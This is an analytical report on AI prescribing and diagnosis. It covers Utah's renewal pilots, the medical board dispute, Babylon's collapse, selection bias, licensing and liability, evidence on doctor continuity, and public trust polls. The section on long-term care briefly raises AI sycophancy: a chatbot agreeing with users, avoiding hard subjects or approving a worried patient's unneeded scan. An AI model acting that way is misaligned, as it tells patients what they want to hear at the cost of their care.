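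Doctronic's contract lists the agreement rate as something to measure but sets no minimum. Utah's second contract, with Legion Health, is stricter. Doctors must agree with Legion's AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. The AI must also hand over any patient who shows signs of suicidal thoughts, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. Doctronic's agreement rates of 91% and 97% would both fall short of Legion's thresholds. But if doctors agree with each other only about nine times in ten, even 98% may be hard to reach honestly. A company could reach it by having its AI refer every slightly difficult case, which is safe but saves little work, or by hiring reviewers who approve almost everything.

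### The medical board's call to stop it

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the program immediately. They had learned of it only after it launched. They wrote that a clinician must reassess the patient at each refill, adjust the dose if necessary and check for side effects and interactions, and that patients who skip this may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

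The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), two officials replied that the board's role is advisory, that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that a doctor was approving every renewal. They also complained that the board had written its letter outside a public meeting. Relations have improved since, and the AI office now has a joint working group with the board.

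The officials' main point addressed the worry about current patients but not the one about the later phases. The American College of Physicians pressed the second worry in a June 25 letter, arguing that agreement between the AI and reviewing doctors does not by itself show that the tool is safe to use alone, and that a refill request can be when someone notices a worsening illness.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy made its best defense in its *Policy Memorandum* of May 6, 2026, which compares the AI with how Americans get refills now. In many practices, a covering doctor works through a queue of requests with little individual review. Telehealth doctors renew prescriptions for people they have never met. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of most drugs without asking the prescriber. Forcing Doctronic to obtain each patient's full medical record would hold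 it to a standard these other routes don't meet, and would shut out some of the 22% of Utah adults who have no primary care provider.

This applies Kohane's question, "Compared with what?", to refills, and the board's letter does describe an ideal refill more than a typical one. But the office conceded that the comparison is imperfect. A pharmacist may know the customer, and an emergency doctor can examine the patient. Drug Topics (2026) notes, for example, that a pharmacist can measure a patient's blood pressure before renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, and Doctronic's AI can't. The office also acknowledged that long-term records are most useful in chronic disease, which is what the program treats.

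It nevertheless recommended that Doctronic only encourage patients to share their records or see a company doctor by video, reasoning that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory tests. That reasoning appears to conflict with the list, which includes levothyroxine for thyroid disease, metformin for diabetes and several drugs that can disturb kidney function or blood salt levels. The same memo gives thyroid and kidney tests as examples of what a full record would add.

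The memo also proposed stricter rules for the riskier drugs. Patients on blood thinners would have to answer questions about bleeding and planned operations before each refill, and those who gave a worrying answer would be referred to a doctor. They would also need to see a doctor after about 90 days. The memo proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list, and the state later told the board that it had removed one drug. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had raised these dangers in public. Some of the experts who vetted the list before launch had evidently missed them, which supports the board's complaint that the state should have consulted it earlier.

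### What renewals can show about diagnosis

A prescription renewal program provides very little evidence about whether AI can diagnose, because a clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, and the AI is not allowed to change either decision. The AI only checks whether there is a reason not to continue the drug, which is a much easier task.

Deciding whether to renew a prescription can require diagnosis. A woman with asthma who needs her inhaler refilled twice as often as before may be getting worse, and an AI that renews it on request would miss that. To measure how often this happens, the state would have to find out how many patients had a new or worsening problem when they asked for a refill, and how many of those the AI sent to a doctor. The published results give only the share of referrals that doctors thought appropriate, so they can't show how many patients the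 AI should have referred but didn't.

Doctronic's evidence on diagnosis comes from a different study, summarized in its proposal to the state, that lists both Doctronic founders as authors. In 500 urgent care visits by telehealth, the AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Experts who reviewed the mismatched diagnoses preferred the AI's in 36.1% of those cases. As with K Health's earlier study of 102,059 visits, agreement with clinicians doesn't establish that the AI was correct. The near-perfect agreement on treatment may mean only that many minor complaints call for the same advice.

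Utah is moving closer to letting AI diagnose patients. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the state had added pilots in acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. Bruce names the four companies as Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reports that two of the state's large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. The Utah Department of Commerce also brought in outside evaluators. About 40 more proposals were waiting when the AI office asked the medical board to help assess them. Zach Boyd, who heads the office, has named pink eye and urinary infections as conditions that AI might diagnose, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026).

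### Care Connect and Counsel Health

In Care Connect, Mass General Brigham's online service, the AI sends a doctor a summary of the patient's answers with a suggested diagnosis and treatment plan, but the doctor makes the decision. K Health supplies the software, a version of which did somewhat better than doctors in the Los Angeles study. Bebinger reports that 12 doctors, logging in from around the country, staffed the service day and night in its first months. It treats colds, rashes, sprains and similar complaints, mild to moderate mental health problems, and chronic conditions such as diabetes and high cholesterol. Patients who need tests go to the network's clinics and laboratories, and those who need an emergency room or a physical exam have to go elsewhere.

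Patients can also choose one of Care Connect's remote doctors as their permanent primary care provider. The network had about 15,000 patients without one when the service began. Doctors disagree about whether the service should go beyond urgent care. Helen Ireland, who manages the program, thinks it can handle routine chronic disease. Michael Barnett, an internist at Mass General Brigham, calls it "a band-aid for a broken system." Steven Lin of Stanford would limit it to immediate problems such as respiratory and urinary infections.

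Counsel Health, which Oura agreed to buy in November 2026, also combines an AI with clinicians who make the medical decisions. The price was $625 million, according to the headline of an article that Parduhn links to. Oura's rings track heart rate and breathing, so they could give the AI some physical information that a typed conversation lacks. But a ring can't replace a physical examination, and people who buy one to monitor their health are unlikely to be typical primary care patients.

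### Babylon

Babylon, a company founded in London in 2013, had made similar promises a decade earlier. Its app offered an AI symptom checker and video appointments with doctors. Through its GP at Hand service, patients could leave their National Health Service practice and register with Babylon's.

In 2018 Babylon announced that its AI had scored 81% on practice questions for the exam that British doctors must pass to become GPs, better than some of the seven doctors it had recruited to take the same test. The health secretary wanted Babylon's GP at Hand service available nationwide. Phil Whitaker, a GP writing in the New Statesman, objected that the questions presented cases already summarised and translated into medical terms. Tests of LLMs on written cases share this weakness.

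The NHS did not consider Babylon's service suitable for pregnant women, and the company discouraged people with complicated chronic illnesses from joining. Babylon mostly wanted healthy adults of working age. The NHS pays practices largely by the number of registered patients, adjusted for age and other factors, so a patient who rarely needs an appointment can be profitable. Other practices were left with a larger share of the people who needed the most care.

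About a quarter of GP at Hand's London patients reportedly left in 2018, many of them to return to their old practices. This suggests that convenience wasn't enough to keep everyone. But some turnover is normal among young Londoners, who move often, so not everyone who left was necessarily dissatisfied.

Babylon went public in New York in 2021, valued at about $4 billion. In the United States it accepted fixed payments to cover all care for large groups of patients, many of them on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. These patients were often sicker than GP at Hand's patients, and their care used up most of the payments. In August 2023 the American business shut down and the British one went into administration, a form of bankruptcy. Another company then bought the British business.

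Babylon's collapse was financial and doesn't prove that its AI was unsafe. Human doctors treated its patients, and its symptom checker was far more primitive than a current LLM. The collapse does show that a high exam score and a growing list of healthy patients gave investors and ministers very little evidence that the company could look after everyone else.

### How patient selection distorts the results

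A service that attracts healthy people will report few errors even if it is bad at recognizing disease. If two companies use the same AI, and it misses one serious illness in five whoever the patient is, the company with healthier patients will report fewer errors.

| | Mostly young, healthy patients | Typical primary care patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Patients with a serious illness | 50 | 500 |
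| Serious illnesses missed | 10 | 100 |
| Missed per 1,000 patients | 1 | 10 |

The first company could truthfully advertise its service as ten times as safe as the second's, even though both use identical software. Patient satisfaction scores would be misleading in the same way, because most people with a cold recover and are pleased.

Selection continues after patients sign up. Doctronic's AI refers 28% of requests to a doctor, so the renewals it approves are the easier ones. Care Connect sends away anyone who needs a physical examination. People who have a bad experience may leave without explaining why and disappear from the company's records. Sending some patients elsewhere is sensible, but this selection means that a service's error rate can't be compared with that of a family doctor who has to see everyone on the list.

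Selection can also make a service look worse than it is. People who turn to a chatbot because they can't find a doctor may have gone years without a checkup. Utah's AI office acknowledges it doesn't know how Doctronic's users differ from other patients.

Companies can partly correct for this by reporting results separately by age and illness, but they can't adjust for differences they haven't recorded. A better method is to follow everyone who was offered the service, including those who declined or left. Mass General Brigham, for example, sent patients without a doctor a letter with a link to Care Connect. If it had sent the letters to a random half of them a few months before the rest, it could have compared emergency visits and blood pressure control in the two groups. Any later difference would probably have come from the offer, because chance would have decided who got it first.

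### License, device, liability and payment

In the United States, states license the people who practice medicine, and the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. An AI that prescribes falls under both systems but fits neither well. State medical licenses were not written for software, and the FDA usually approves products for a defined purpose, while a chatbot may discuss almost anything.

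Federal law exempts some software that advises clinicians from FDA device regulation if they can check the basis for its advice themselves, but the exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients directly. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states oversee, and they wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signaled it doesn't plan to intervene. This leaves Utah's AI office as the main check on the program before patients use it. In July, five AI specialists oversaw the program, none of them doctors, though the state has since listed several clinicians on a wider advisory group.

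Liability is less settled. If a doctor approves an AI's plan and the patient is harmed, the patient can sue the doctor for malpractice, and a court will ask what a reasonable doctor would have done. If no doctor was involved, the patient might sue the company for malpractice or for selling a defective product, and few courts have had to decide which standard applies to an AI. Utah's contract preserves patients' right to sue but doesn't set the standard. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), by Michelle Mello of Stanford, found it unclear how far the contract would hold Doctronic accountable for injuries, TechTarget reports.

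Doctronic had stated in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied that its services created a doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The company was therefore treating its AI as the practice of medicine for regulatory purposes while disclaiming the duties that come with practicing it. Utah's AI office proposed in May that none of these terms should apply to renewals, and later told the medical board that improvements to the program included changes to clarify liability.

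Insurers' payment rules may hold back autonomous care as much as the law does. American insurers generally pay for services that a licensed clinician provides, so when an AI decides alone, usually nobody can bill them. The company has to charge patients directly, find an employer to pay, or use the AI to attract customers to another service, such as video visits. Care Connect's doctors can bill insurers, and Mass General Brigham planned to open the service to all insured residents of Massachusetts and New Hampshire. The payment rules therefore favor hybrid care whether or not the doctor's review improves the decision. Uninsured patients, who might gain most from cheap AI care, have to pay for it themselves.

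A company that earns a fee for each AI consultation has a reason to encourage unnecessary ones. Paying a fixed sum per patient removes that incentive but rewards companies for attracting people who are rarely ill, as it did with Babylon, unless the sum is sufficiently higher for sicker patients.

### Licensing AI like a doctor

In *JAMA* in May 2026, Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed a framework for licensing AI that does clinical work. Wachter and Emanuel disagree about whether AI alone will provide the best care, but a licensing system would be useful whoever is right. It would give companies a lawful way to offer autonomous care and let regulators revoke their licenses if the care was bad. It could also make the real-world studies that Emanuel agrees are lacking easier to run.

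Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has made a similar case in *Health Affairs*. He told Perrone that Utah had in effect given a medical license to something that isn't human, "whether or not we want to call it that." Bressman doesn't oppose AI prescribing, but he wants common standards first, like those medicine adopted for doctors to protect patients from uneven training.

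Utah's AI office has outlined how licensing might work. The FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor it through a "digital residency", and the licensing division would then oversee the AI as it does doctors. The residency is the most useful part, because treating real patients would reveal weaknesses that an exam can't. The office is also considering AI that works under a doctor's supervision, structured clinical trials, and continuous monitoring for bias and declining performance.

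One objection to licensing AI the way doctors are licensed is that AI is less predictable. Licensing a doctor after an exam and a few years' supervised work is reasonable because people who can manage hard cases can nearly always manage easy ones. In the Mount Sinai test, ChatGPT Health recognized strokes and meningitis but repeatedly underestimated the severity of the same asthma attack. An AI would need tests on many more kinds of patient than a trainee doctor sees, including patients who leave out the important symptom.

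A company can also replace the model behind its service overnight, whereas a doctor stays roughly the same person after getting a license. Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to a tool after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Regulators could require a new test after every significant update, but this would slow improvements, including ones that make the AI safer. A reasonable compromise would be to test each new version on a fixed set of hard cases and let it treat only a small share of patients until the results are in.

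A medical board can suspend a careless doctor, whose mistakes reach perhaps 2,500 patients, but a faulty AI could make the same mistake with millions, and suspending it could leave them all without care on the same day. A regulator might hesitate to suspend it, particularly where it had replaced the local doctors. The license would therefore need to require the company to keep enough clinicians available to take over.

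The American College of Physicians objects to the purpose of such a license because it opposes letting an AI approve renewals without a doctor reviewing them at the time. Supporters of licensing could answer that some states already waive their rules one company at a time, which protects patients less than a common standard would. Texas and Wyoming also have waivers for AI, and lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced bills to license AI medical services. If each state sets its own test, companies are likely to start in the state with the easiest test.

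## Long-term care and trust: cohort studies and opinion surveys

Nearly all the research on AI so far evaluates care one visit or one decision at a time. In the simulated consultations, every doctor was meeting the patient for the first time, so none could use what a family doctor learns over the years. The physician Lisa Rosenbaum describes what such comparisons miss in *Immeasurable Excellence* (2025), an essay on losing a long-standing doctor. Shaywitz's *Can We Ride the GenAI Wave Without Getting Subsumed by It?* retells one of her stories, in which a patient she was looking after in the hospital insisted that she keep the patient's own doctor informed because "He will want to know."

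If a known doctor matters this much, patients who have one should be healthier than similar patients who don't. Many researchers have looked for this difference and most have found it, but its size depends heavily on the study method.

### Years with the same doctor

Nearly everyone in Norway has a named GP, so national records show how long each person has had the same one. *Continuity in general practice as predictor of mortality* (Sandvik, Hetlevik and colleagues, 2021) used these records to study 4.55 million people. The table shows the odds of three events in 2018 relative to people in their first year with a GP.

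| Years with the same GP | Death | Emergency hospital admission | Use of out-of-hours care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2–3 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 4–5 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 6–10 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 11–15 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| More than 15 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

These odds are adjusted for differences between patients and between doctors, and the adjustment is large. In the raw data, people who had kept their GP for more than 15 years were twice as likely to die that year (1.4% compared with 0.7%), mainly because they were on average 21 years older. Sandvik and colleagues adjusted for age, education, country of birth, serious illnesses and several other factors, but not income. Their illness score also leaves out psychiatric conditions, although a person with severe mental illness may move often, change doctors each time and die young whoever the doctor is.

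Sandvik and colleagues argue that the steady fall in risk with each extra year indicates that continuity is the cause. But people with settled homes and jobs could both keep their doctors longer and live longer, which would produce the same pattern.

### When illness breaks continuity

Other studies measure continuity as the share of a patient's visits that are with their usual doctor. This creates a different problem, since someone who suddenly falls ill will take the first available appointment with any doctor. The illness both lowers the patient's continuity and puts them in the hospital, which makes it look as if seeing an unfamiliar doctor caused the admission.

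Hetlevik, Holmås and Monstad (2021), in *Continuity of care, measurement and association with hospital admission and mortality*, avoided this problem by measuring continuity in two ways. For 757,873 Norwegians aged 60 to 90, they used each patient's own share of visits with their GP, and then the share among all the other patients on the same GP's list, which one patient's sudden illness can't change. The table shows the difference associated with a 20-percentage-point rise in continuity, for instance from 70% to 90% of visits.

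| | Using the patient's own visits | Using the GP's other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency admissions, all causes | 5.8% fewer | 1.6% fewer |
| Emergency admissions that good primary care can often prevent | 8.1% fewer | 1.9% fewer |
| Deaths | 8.3% fewer | no detectable difference |

The second measure may understate the benefit, because a patient's continuity can differ a lot from the average for the GP's list. Still, the results suggest much of the usual association comes from sick people seeing whichever doctor is free.

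This also weakens the best summary of the field. In *Personal GP continuity improves healthcare outcomes in primary care populations*, Engström, André and colleagues (2025) reviewed 18 studies covering about 15 million patients. They concluded, with moderate certainty, that higher continuity probably reduces premature deaths and hospital admissions by 10% to 15% and emergency department visits by 10% to 20%. Only four of the studies measured deaths. One was Hetlevik's, from which they counted the 8.3% reduction but not the second analysis, which found no link.

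*Primary Health Care Services and Continuity of Care*, a newer study of older people, also had mixed results. Those who saw a GP they already knew had a 20% lower risk of an emergency department visit than those who saw a new one, but for those who saw their usual GP, the risk was only 7% lower. If familiarity explained the lower risk, the reduction should have been at least as large for patients who saw their usual GP. Perhaps the people who kept going back to one doctor were sicker in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

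A randomized trial would settle much of this, but nobody has completed one in general practice. England tried giving every patient aged 75 or over a named GP. According to Sandvik and colleagues, an evaluation two years later found that patients were no more likely to see the same doctor, and that emergency admissions had not fallen.

### When the doctor leaves

Patients whose doctor retires or moves away provide better evidence, because they did nothing to cause the break. *The value of relationships in healthcare* (Sabety, 2023) studied Americans who lost a long-standing primary care doctor in this way. Among these patients, deaths and emergency department visits rose by 4% and hospital admissions by 3%. The increases were larger for patients who had been with the doctor longer.

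A 4% rise means that if 50 of 1,000 older patients would normally die in a year, 52 would die instead. The effect would be far larger if the whole Norwegian association were causal. A patient who went from more than 15 years with one GP to a first year with another would then have odds of dying about a third higher (1 ÷ 0.75). The two studies cover different countries and lengths of relationship, so they needn't agree exactly, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that most of the Norwegian association has other causes.

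Even the 4% may not be entirely due to the lost relationship. Shaywitz, citing Rosenbaum's essay, reports that more than three-quarters of patients who lose a primary care doctor never form a relationship with another. Some of the harm may come from having no primary care at all, which an AI could more plausibly remedy. The effect is larger after longer relationships, which suggests that the relationship itself matters, although patients with long relationships may also be older and frailer.

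Results from other countries are mixed. *The Effects of Resigning GPs on Patient Healthcare Utilization* (Monsees and Westphal, 2025) followed 383,502 German patients whose GP had stopped practicing. They found a new GP within about three months on average but remained 5% less likely to see one in any given quarter. The new GPs ordered fewer blood tests and recorded fewer cases of heart failure and diabetes, probably because they saw the patients less often, but deaths did not rise.

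The Swedish results bear most directly on AI. Large group practices provide primary care in Sweden, and every GP in the practice can read the patient's record. *Left by a Trusted Physician and Colleague* (Ellegård, Kjellsson and Monsees, 2025) studied 21,737 patients who had made 74% of their visits to one GP before that GP left. These patients had about 10% fewer phone consultations than patients at the same practice whose GP stayed. The researchers found no change in emergency hospital stays, cancer diagnoses or prescriptions for chronic disease.

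This study comes close to testing what happens when patients lose their doctor but the practice keeps their records. It suggests that a complete record in a familiar practice can replace much of what one doctor knows. But the patients still had human doctors, some of whom they had already met. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a 3% rise in hospital admissions like the one Sabety found. The main analysis included only people who were still living in the region four years later, so it can't show whether deaths increased.

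A change of doctor can even help patients. Ellegård and colleagues cite research from several countries in which patients whose GP left were diagnosed with cancer or chronic disease sooner, partly because someone new examined them. A doctor who has heard the same complaint for ten years may have stopped investigating it.

### What an AI with a long memory could reproduce

Researchers have proposed several ways in which a known doctor might improve care, and an AI could reproduce some of them better than others.

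Knowledge of the patient's history is the easiest part of long-term care for an AI to provide. It could keep every word of 20 years of conversations, including which drug caused a rash in 2009, whereas a doctor relies on short notes and a fading memory. But it may lack context that nobody has recorded. For example, a patient's daughter who used to sort the pills each week may have moved away. A family doctor may know this from treating the daughter too. An AI could find out by asking who helps at home, but only if its developers had designed it to ask and the patient thought the question worth answering.

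It's less clear whether people would disclose more to an AI or to a doctor they know. The review *Continuity of care in UK primary care* reports that patients feel more trust and comfort with a GP who knows their history. But according to the policy organization Texas 2036, 36% of Americans who had asked AI about their health told KFF that a major reason was feeling more comfortable looking things up privately. Both can be true, since someone might tell a trusted doctor about their drinking and ask an AI about a sexual problem. If the AI remembered everything and shared it with a clinic, however, it would no longer be private, which could remove one of the reasons people confide in it.

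Engström and colleagues report that repeated contact with the same doctor makes patients more willing to take prescribed drugs. An AI might have the same effect through frequent contact instead of familiarity, as the voice assistant in the small insulin trial seems to have done within weeks.

Restraint in testing is the mechanism with the weakest support. In theory, a doctor who has seen a patient through three harmless episodes of chest pain can wait where a stranger would order a scan. But in Germany the new doctors ordered fewer blood tests than the old ones, and probably missed disease as a result. Monsees and Westphal also describe an Austrian study in which spending rose after a GP left, so the effect may depend on how busy the new doctor is and how insurers pay for care. An AI with a full record could apply the same reasoning as the family doctor, provided it doesn't just agree when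 a worried patient asks for a scan.

A doctor's sense of responsibility is the hardest part of continuity for an AI to reproduce. Developers can program an AI to message a patient a week later and ask whether the fever has gone, which many doctors have no time to do. But Rosenbaum's patient was describing a doctor who would be troubled by bad news and act on it without being asked. Nobody has measured how much of the benefit of continuity comes from this sense of responsibility.

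Engström and colleagues warn that long relationships can also delay diagnosis, because a doctor who has grown fond of a patient may avoid a difficult subject. An AI has no friendship to protect, but its tendency to agree with users could lead it to avoid difficult subjects too.

### What a typed conversation leaves out

A doctor who sees the same patient repeatedly can compare how they look and behave today with how they normally do. Suppose a man of 70 comes in for a blood pressure prescription. He has lost weight, his shirt is stained, and he lets his wife answer the questions. His doctor remembers a talkative, well-dressed man and starts to consider dementia, depression or cancer. In a typed conversation with an AI, the same man would ask for a refill, answer a few questions correctly and get the refill. The AI couldn't ask about a change that he hadn't mentioned and that wasn't in his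 record.

More equipment would help with part of this. An AI could compare video calls from different years, and a scale or wearable device could report weight and movement. It might notice from years of messages that a patient's sentences had become confused, which a doctor who sees the patient twice a year could miss. These systems would need their own tests, and they still couldn't feel a lump or smell alcohol on someone's breath.

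The objection that AI lacks context about the patient is therefore strong against AI that works only from text, and strongest for older patients with several illnesses. It matters less for a healthy adult with a urinary infection, because how the patient looked last year has little bearing on the treatment.

### Patients with no doctor to lose

Muthu Alagappan, a co-founder of Counsel Health, responds to Rosenbaum that 100 million Americans have no relationship with a doctor. He has a product to sell, but independent figures support the general point. Fewer than half of American adults have a long-term primary care relationship, and in England only 16% of patients could consistently see their preferred GP in 2023, as *Implementing relational continuity in general practice* notes. For patients without this continuity, comparing AI with a doctor who has known them for 15 years sets a standard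 that their current care doesn't meet.

This reply works for people who have no regular doctor now, but it doesn't show that AI would leave existing relationships intact. Engström and colleagues cite a study in which patients needed eight consultations with the same GP before they had an even chance of calling the relationship deep. At 2.7 consultations a year, the Norwegian average, that takes three years. If an AI handled half of those visits, it would take six. Many of the visits the AI handled would be for colds and rashes, which need little medical skill but give the doctor and patient a chance to get to know each other.

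AI could also free doctors to spend longer with the patients who need them. Bodenheimer and colleagues propose a "triad" of patient, clinician and AI health coach, in which the AI supports the relationship instead of replacing it. By contrast, doctors at Counsel Health see 15 to 20 or more patients an hour, or at most four minutes each, and approve or reject the AI's plan with a click. Whether AI strengthens continuity of care will depend on how clinics use the time it saves.

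### Who asks AI about their health

According to the Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Polls* (2026), 22% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they had used chatbots for health information, and people still relied most on health care providers for accurate advice. KFF put use in the past year at about a third, and question wording probably explains much of the difference. In May, KFF (2026) asked "How often, if at all, do you use" a given source "to find health information and advice?", with answers ranging from every day to never. Someone who had asked a chatbot about one rash in the past year would count toward KFF's past-year figure but might answer "never" to this question.

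Use of AI for health information varies with age, but the youngest adults aren't the most frequent users. Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media* reports that people aged 18 to 29 rely more on social media than on AI, while those aged 30 to 49 turn to AI more often, as do people with higher incomes and more education. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* found the biggest increases among adults aged 45 and over.

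In KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), most people who used AI for health information said they wanted quick answers. Only about one in five gave trouble affording or getting care as a major reason, though the share was higher among young and lower-income people. Those who did make up roughly 6% of all adults, or many millions of people. Most of the other users could presumably have seen a doctor.

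### What people say they would accept

People are more cautious when pollsters ask about AI in their own medical care. HealthDay's *Americans May Be Losing Trust for AI in Health Care* (2026) reports that in a poll for Ohio State University's medical center, 42% were open to AI in their care, down from 52% in 2024. The share who thought AI could make health care more efficient also fell, from 64% to 55%. But being open to AI "as part of" one's care could mean accepting software that takes notes or a machine that prescribes, so the decline isn't necessarily about AI doctors.

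In a Pew survey from June 2026, people's comfort with AI in healthcare depended on the task. A solid majority were comfortable with AI scheduling appointments, and more than half with AI analyzing scans and test results under a professional's supervision, but most had qualms about AI handling diagnosis or treatment (CBS News, *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims*). Respondents thus favored hybrid care over autonomous AI care. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that Pew also found that people want to know when AI plays a part in their care.

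Yet many Americans already use chatbots for diagnosis. Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, reports on 3,488 adults whom Pew also surveyed that June. Their reasons for using chatbots included working out a diagnosis on their own and understanding lab results. Such use and objections to AI diagnosis do not necessarily conflict. A person can ask a chatbot what a symptom might mean and still want a doctor to decide, and the people who object to AI diagnosis may not be the ones who use it.

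General questions like these poorly predict what patients would choose because they leave out the alternative. Someone who dislikes the idea of an AI diagnosis might still prefer getting one today to waiting four months for an appointment. A better survey would include that choice, vary the length of the wait, and have separate questions about renewing a prescription and starting a new one.

### Whether the trust is deserved

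Nearly all the chatbot users Pew surveyed found the health information helpful, which shows that they were satisfied but not that the answers were right. People who found chatbots useless have probably stopped using them, and a user who was falsely reassured would call the information helpful until the illness got worse.

Confidence also seems to have grown. In KFF's earlier polling, half of AI users were not confident that they could tell true from false information from a chatbot. Fierce Healthcare reports that by 2026 most people who used AI for health were confident, and few checked what they read. The two polls covered different groups, and some of the extra confidence may be justified because chatbots have become more accurate. But the Oxford participants had trouble picking out a chatbot's correct suggestions, which is a reason to doubt that confidence reflects skill.

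In one poll, about 42% of people who asked AI about a physical health problem never followed up with a doctor or other professional. Whether this is good or dangerous depends on how many of them needed care. Suppose 1,000 people ask, and 50 of them have something serious. If the 420 who don't follow up are all healthy, AI has prevented 420 unnecessary appointments. If they include 30 of the 50, it has helped to delay treatment for most of the people who needed it. The poll can't show which happened, because nobody examined the people who didn't follow up.

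Some people may also trust AI because they mistakenly think it is an independent check on the medical profession. Kennedy said at the September summit that AI would let Americans "fact check their own medical advice." Emanuel objects in *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts* (Perrone, 2026) that AI draws on the medical literature, so "what you're actually getting is medical expertise." A patient who turns to a chatbot to escape the medical profession will mostly get the profession's advice, though that advice may be good.

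NORC found slightly higher trust in AI among people without regular access to care. They may value it more because they have no alternative, or they may have had fewer chances to discover its mistakes because no doctor corrects what the chatbot told them.
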